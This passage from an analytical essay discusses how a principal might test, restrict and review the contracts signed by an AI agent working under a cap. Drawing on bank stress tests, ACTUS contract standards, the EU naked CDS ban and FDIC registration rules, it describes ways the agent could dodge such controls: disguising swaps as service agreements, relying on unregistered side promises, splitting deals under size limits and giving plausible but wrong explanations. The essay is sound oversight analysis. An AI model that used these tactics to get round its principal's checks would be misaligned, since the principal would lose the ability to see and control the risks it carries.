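Trading positions have their own measurement date, and results can depend heavily on it. The Federal Reserve (2025) reported that unusual behaviour by clients in early October 2024, when it measured positions for the 2025 test, had greatly reduced some banks' trading losses. This can happen without anyone gaming the test. Averaging two years' results would spread out such an effect without removing it. If a bank's result looked 2 percentage points too good in one year, its buffer would be 1 point too low for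 two years, instead of 2 points too low for one.

Barr would prefer to separate the test from capital requirements, so that regulators could change it freely and banks would gain less from beating it. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also wants to use the test to find weaknesses rather than to set capital. The drawback is that even banks with unusual risks would face a more uniform requirement.

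#### What a principal can do differently

A principal has more freedom than the Federal Reserve because it doesn't have to consult its agent publicly. Outside review is still worthwhile, since a secret model can be wrong for years without anyone noticing, but a third party can check the model without showing it to the agent. Even then, the agent may learn a good deal about the test from its own scores.

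A reasonable compromise is for the principal to tell the agent what kinds of event the test covers, then draw the specific scenarios at random after locking the records. Suppose there are 100 scenarios and the agent's holdings suffer a disastrous loss in only one. A test of ten scenarios has a 10% chance of including that one. If the principal draws a new ten each quarter and the weakness remains, the chance of finding it rises to about 34% after a year and 72% after three.

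The principal could also name a loss it could not survive and search for events that would cause it, which bank supervisors call a reverse stress test. An agent can't pass this test by choosing holdings that do well in a standard list of scenarios. But the search can be very hard in a large network, and the principal can't rely on it to find hidden tampering that no fast test detects.

### Help from a second AI

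A principal could ask a second AI system to explain the files. This would save a lot of reading, but whether it improves the principal's judgement depends on how often the explanations are right and whether people notice when they are wrong.

The general evidence is not very encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Having the AI explain its answers made no significant difference to these results.

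Persuasive explanations can also do harm. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz while either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them of a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the paid human persuaders. It made quiz takers more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. An explainer that shares the agent's mistakes, perhaps because both run on the same model, could therefore leave a principal worse informed and more confident.

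Two AI systems that argue against each other may be safer than one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading a debate between two AI advisers than after consulting a single one. A principal could ask one system to argue that the holdings can survive a counterparty's failure and another to argue that they can't.

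None of these experiments tested whether people understood a group's contracts, and claims about a pandemic are quite different from a file of swaps. One advantage of contracts is that an explanation can cite the clause it relies on, so staff can check it in a minute or two. Checking that the explanation hasn't left out another clause takes much longer.

A question test can measure whether the second AI helps. The principal could give one group of staff the files alone and another group the files with the AI's explanations, then compare their scores and times. The principal should also plant errors in the explanations. If staff answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly but catch only 5 of 20 planted errors, they are mostly repeating what the AI told them.

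## Can rules limit which contracts an agent may sign?

Tests of understanding usually reveal a problem only after the agent has signed the contracts that cause it. A principal could instead restrict what the agent may sign. It could permit only certain types of contract, refuse to honour any contract missing from its own records, or forbid contracts that exist mainly to avoid a cap.

### A list of permitted types

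A permitted list is easiest to enforce if software can read every contract on it. ACTUS (Algorithmic Contract Types Unified Standards) classifies financial contracts by their pattern of payments. ACTUS's *Contract Type* lists 18 types, of which seven are loans or interest-bearing accounts and the others include shares, swaps, options, futures and guarantees. Software can calculate every payment from a contract's terms and an assumed path for prices and interest rates. For a three-year loan of $1 million at 5%, it would calculate three interest payments of $50,000 and a final repayment of $1 million.

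According to ACTUS's *Understanding Financial Contracts and Systems*, fewer than three dozen algorithms can represent most payment obligations, so a short list of permitted contracts need not exclude much ordinary finance. ACTUS may also become an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) began a second round on the proposal in August 2026.

Software can both read and enforce a list of permitted contracts. D-ASA, a specification for debt contracts on a blockchain, uses a narrow set of ACTUS terms and requires software to reject any contract that does not fit. An agent might still try to pass off a total return swap as a service agreement. FINOS's *Product Model* documents another machine-readable standard, which infers a product's type from its economic terms instead of relying on such labels.

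ACTUS covers payments but not control, so it has no type for a management agreement. Some legal terms are also hard to code. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, assumes in its credit derivatives guidelines that some provisions will stay in ordinary text. A principal who checked only the coded terms could miss those provisions.

### Simple types in combination

ACTUS contracts can refer to one another. ACTUS's *Contract Structure* describes a field that identifies a contract's underlying contracts, such as the two sides of a swap or the debt that a guarantee covers. An agent could use these references to build a structure that is hard to understand, even if each contract in it is permitted.

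For example, ACTUS's *Option (OPTNS)* says an option may be based on a loan, a swap, a currency deal, a share or a commodity. It does not mention options on other options. But an option on the shares of a heavily indebted company would have the same effect as an option on an option, because such shares behave like options.

Combining contracts also multiplies the cases to check. *Contract as Automaton* (2015), a paper from the US Treasury's research office, argues that a well-written financial contract is a finite-state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. If each of 27 contracts can be paid up, late or in default, the set has about 7.6 trillion (3^27) possible combinations of states. Software can check the contracts one at a time if they are independent, but may not be able to if they depend on one another.

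A principal therefore needs a rule on combinations too. One rule would forbid any payment that depends on whether a third party defaults. This would exclude the naked credit default swaps that can make a network hard to analyze. Read literally, it would also exclude ordinary guarantees, which landlords and banks often want from a parent company. The principal could make an exception when the defaulting party owes the recipient at least as much as the contract pays.

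Another rule could let payments depend only on published figures, such as an interest rate or the price of a listed share, not on another contract or a private company's shares. For pools of assets, the principal could require Zuckerman's certified diagrams if they become practical.

These rules would not cover contracts that the counterparties sign with others. ACTUS's *Fundamentals* treats a contract's terms as known but counterparty risk as unknown.

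### The European ban on naked swaps

The European Union has tried a rule on combinations. Since 1 November 2012, it has barred investors from buying credit default swaps on its member governments unless they hold an offsetting risk, such as the government's bonds. *Regulation of uncovered sovereign credit default swaps* describes this ban on "naked" swaps as the first such regulation in the world.

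The same regulation restricts short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed bonds, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Howell (2016) explains in *Regulatory Intervention in the European Sovereign Credit Default Swap Market* that a naked swap is functionally equivalent to short selling the bonds. Unlike a cap on entities, which restricts only one form of ownership, the EU regulation therefore restricts two forms of the same bet.

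The ban clearly reduced trading. ISDA's *Adverse Liquidity Effects of the EU Uncovered Sovereign CDS Ban* (2014) reported sharp falls in the volume and number of trades. ISDA represents firms that lost business, but Meyfredi and O’Kane's *An Examination of the Impact of the EU Ban on Naked Purchases* also found that the ban directly reduced trading. Swap prices tended to move before bond prices until the ban, after which bond prices moved first in most core EU countries.

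Silva, Vieira and Vieira (2017), in *The EU ban on uncovered sovereign credit default swaps*, concluded that the ban had harmed the market overall. According to CFA Institute's *The EU Ban on Uncovered Sovereign Credit Default Swaps* (2017), swap prices became less volatile, especially for riskier countries, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened and prices took longer to reflect news.

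*Effectiveness of policy and regulation in European sovereign credit risk markets* (Buse, Schienle and Urban, 2019) was more favourable, finding that the ban did more than the other policies studied to reduce how far volatility in one government's swaps spread to others. The EU's markets regulator also reported that governments' credit spreads, the extra return investors demand for the risk of default, had narrowed by about 0.26 percentage points since March 2012, according to GlobalCapital's *ESMA Sees Spreads Tighten Post-Naked Sov CDS Ban*. That figure is weak evidence for the ban, because the European Central Bank's promise in July 2012 to do whatever it took to preserve the euro calmed the same markets.

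The ban made some firms' hedges less effective. ISDA explains that asset managers, company treasurers and insurers use indices of credit default swaps to offset risks they cannot easily insure directly, but trading fell in the index that covered Western European governments. Dealers were also still unsure what the ban allowed on the morning it took effect, according to *EU short-selling ban hits liquidity, hikes uncertainty*.

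The EU's definition of "covered" is looser than the one in the proofs about networks, where the reference entity must owe the holder money. The EU lets an investor buy a swap on a government to hedge other assets whose value tracks that government's debt, such as shares in a local bank. The studies of the ban show that a rule on combinations can change what people sign. They measured trading and prices, not how easily anyone could work out who would lose in a crisis, so they don't show that such a rule makes the remaining contracts easier to understand.

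### Refusing to honour unregistered promises

Under American law, a bank may make almost any side agreement, but one missing from the bank's records generally cannot be enforced after the bank fails.

The rule began with a 1942 Supreme Court case. D'Oench, Duhme, a securities firm, had given a bank a promissory note, and the bank had secretly agreed not to call for payment. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, later acquired the note. The Court held that the firm could not use the secret agreement as a defence.

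Congress added a similar rule in 1950, now section 1823(e) of title 12 of the US Code. As the FDIC's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* sets out, an agreement that would reduce the FDIC's interest in a failed bank's asset is invalid against it unless the agreement meets four conditions:

- It is in writing.
- The bank and the other party signed it when the bank acquired the asset.
- The bank's board or loan committee approved it, and the minutes record the approval.
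- It has been in the bank's official records ever since.

In *Langley v. FDIC* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that officials often have to value a failed bank overnight and rely on its files. The conditions also make senior staff consider unusual loans and stop bank employees and borrowers from inventing new terms when the bank is about to fail. The Langleys claimed their bank had misled them about the size of the land they bought with its loan. The Court held they could not use this defence, even if the bank had lied and the FDIC knew it.

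The Fifth Circuit applied the rule in *BY Equities, L.L.C. v. Carver Theater Productions, L.L.C.* (February 2026). A New Orleans theatre company had signed a note for about $1.6 million. Its owner, who had guaranteed the debt, said a bank executive had promised that tax credits alone would repay it. The court treated the executive as having admitted making this promise, but held that an oral promise could not change the written note. The bank had failed in 2017, and a firm that later bought the debt won the case.

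#### What a principal could copy

A principal could keep a register of contracts and announce that its agent has no authority to sign any contract that isn't in it. Counterparties would then have a strong reason to insist on registration. In the converted group, each outside holder relies on a swap to cover a possible $1 million loss. If the chance of that loss is 2% a year, the protection is worth about $20,000 a year on average, and any sensible holder would do an hour of paperwork to secure it.

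A privately announced limit on which contracts an agent may sign is weaker than one set by statute. A counterparty that knew about the limit could hardly argue that the principal had led it to believe the agent could sign, but one that had never heard of the limit might. A court could also order the group to pay for goods it had kept.

The register should state every promise plainly. In *Fed. Deposit Ins. Corp. v. Robert L. O'neil* (1987), the Seventh Circuit refused to count an agreement that was implicit in the files and clear only to someone who knew the negotiations well. Such a rule would help a principal find hidden terms but not understand difficult ones. A contract that meets the four conditions binds the FDIC even if the FDIC did not know about it, and an agent could likewise register 27 contracts that nobody at the principal understood.

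#### What it costs honest parties

In *Might Does Not Make Right*, Galves (1996) criticises the American rule because it punished people who had done nothing wrong. Borrowers and banks often agree orally to extend a loan or change its interest rate, and these promises may be valid while the bank is solvent. Rhetta Sweeney borrowed $1.6 million from a savings bank for a property project. A state court found that the bank had committed fraud and awarded her about $4 million. After the bank failed, the federal agency that took it over used the rule to cancel the award but kept the judgment for the loan.

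According to a senator quoted by Galves, regulators had invoked the doctrine 5,145 times since 1989, and courts had dismissed 97% of the claims by vendors and individuals because of it. Regulators replied that they could not easily disprove an alleged oral promise because the failed bank's staff had often left. A principal that took no part in its agent's negotiations has a similar problem, though it can at least require the agent to record them.

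The figures also suggest that the rule is a limited deterrent. More than 40 years after the D'Oench decision, thousands of people were still relying on promises that could not bind a receiver. Many had probably never heard of the rule. Galves proposed standard forms to tell borrowers about it and help them file their agreements. A principal could send a similar notice with every contract.

#### Promises that nobody needs to enforce

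The rule has little effect on promises that people keep for other reasons. In December 2007, for example, Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had sponsored onto its own balance sheet. No contract required it to rescue them, but it had its reputation and future business to protect.

An agent could tell an outside holder that the group always looks after its partners, and a holder that expected years of profitable deals might accept this instead of a registered guarantee. Barclays, by contrast, wanted cash it could claim, and a letter secured its money in Chewco. A registration rule would probably have forced the parties to disclose that agreement or stopped the deal.

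### Judging a contract by its purpose

Courts can also look at what a transaction is for. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory set up a company that existed for less than a week, so that shares she took out of another company would not be taxed as a dividend. She had followed the wording of the tax law, but in 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose.

Congress put a version of this approach, the economic substance test, into the tax code in 2010. Where the test is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. Federal income tax savings do not count toward either requirement. The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction.

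Many countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which let tax authorities cancel the tax benefit of an abusive scheme even if it follows the letter of the law. Britain's rule applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, and officials must consult an independent panel before using it.

For an agent under a cap, the test could be whether it would have signed the same contracts without the cap. In the earlier cost model, a bundle of three contracts costs $1,200 a year and a company costs $1,000, so the agent would not have signed any of the nine bundles. The test does not require proof of bad intentions, so it also covers innocent substitution. However, bundles that cost less than a company would pass, and they would take just as long to review.

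#### Rules or standards?

A fixed list is a rule because its author decides what it covers before anyone acts, while a test of purpose is a standard because someone decides what it covers afterwards, case by case. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor, argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write but standards take more work to apply, so rules make more sense for frequent, similar cases. For example, if a rule takes 100 hours to write and six minutes to apply, and judging a contract's purpose takes five hours, the rule saves time after about 20 contracts.

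In 1999, the tax law scholar David Weisbach pointed out that rule-writers may ignore a rare transaction, but if their rule treats it too favourably, people will seek it out until it is no longer rare. Closing each gap makes the rules longer and more complicated, whereas a standard can cover the gaps without listing them. Weisbach's argument seems especially strong for an AI agent, which can search for gaps with little effort and use the same one hundreds of times. A principal could therefore use rules for routine contracts and a standard for unusual ones.

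#### Do purpose tests deter people?

Evidence on deterrence is limited, partly because nobody can count the schemes people decided not to try. Son of BOSS, the tax shelter that replaced BOSS, spread in the late 1990s even though courts had been applying tests of purpose and substance for decades. The threat of a challenge did not deter its users, but the American tax authority later recovered much of the money, collecting more than $3.2 billion from them by 2005. A principal might find it harder to unwind its agent's contracts, because the counterparties also have rights.

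A more basic objection is that someone has to understand a set of contracts to judge its purpose, and the principal did not understand them. A partial answer is to require the agent, before signing, to explain the purpose of the whole set to a reviewer within an hour, and to block the deal if it fails. The reviewer would only have to see that the group was selling nine companies and taking back their profits and control, without pricing every contract. But the agent might give a plausible explanation that was wrong, so the reviewer would still have to check it against the contracts.

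### Which of the 27 contracts would each restriction stop?

| Restriction | Nine swaps | Nine options | Nine management agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ACTUS's 18 types | probably allowed | allowed | no matching type |
| Only loans, plain interest-rate swaps and ordinary services | stopped | stopped | allowed |
| No payment that depends on a third party's default | allowed | allowed | allowed |
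| Payments depend only on published figures | stopped | stopped | allowed if the fee is fixed |
| Unregistered contracts have no force | allowed once registered | allowed once registered | allowed once registered |
| No contracts that the agent would have rejected without the cap | stopped | stopped | stopped |

The default rule stops none of the contracts because the swaps depend on the value of shares, not formally on anyone's default. The purpose test stops all 27 contracts only if the principal judges them together, because a management agreement looks like ordinary business on its own. American tax courts sometimes deal with this problem by treating a planned series of steps as a single transaction.

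Even the narrow list has a gap. If a building company makes $80,000 a year, the property company could recover that profit without a swap by charging the building company's new owner an $80,000 management fee. The contracts in Chinese VIEs transfer income in a similar way. Requiring fixed fees would close the gap, but many honest property managers earn a percentage of the rent and would have to change how they charge.

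A list that is too narrow also leaves the group with risks it could cheaply avoid. If the property company has a $1 million variable-rate loan, a rise from 5% to 8% costs it an extra $30,000 a year. ACTUS has separate types for plain interest-rate swaps and interest-rate caps, so a principal can permit these hedges while excluding swaps on private companies.

Registration and review slow down the group's other work. If the agent signs 1,000 contracts a year, registering them at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, although software could do most of it. Reviewing the purpose of each contract for five hours would take 5,000 hours, more than two people's full-time work. The principal could review only contracts above a certain size, but the agent might then split a large contract into small ones. The size limit should therefore apply to the combined value of all contracts the group signs with the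 same counterparty and firms related to it.
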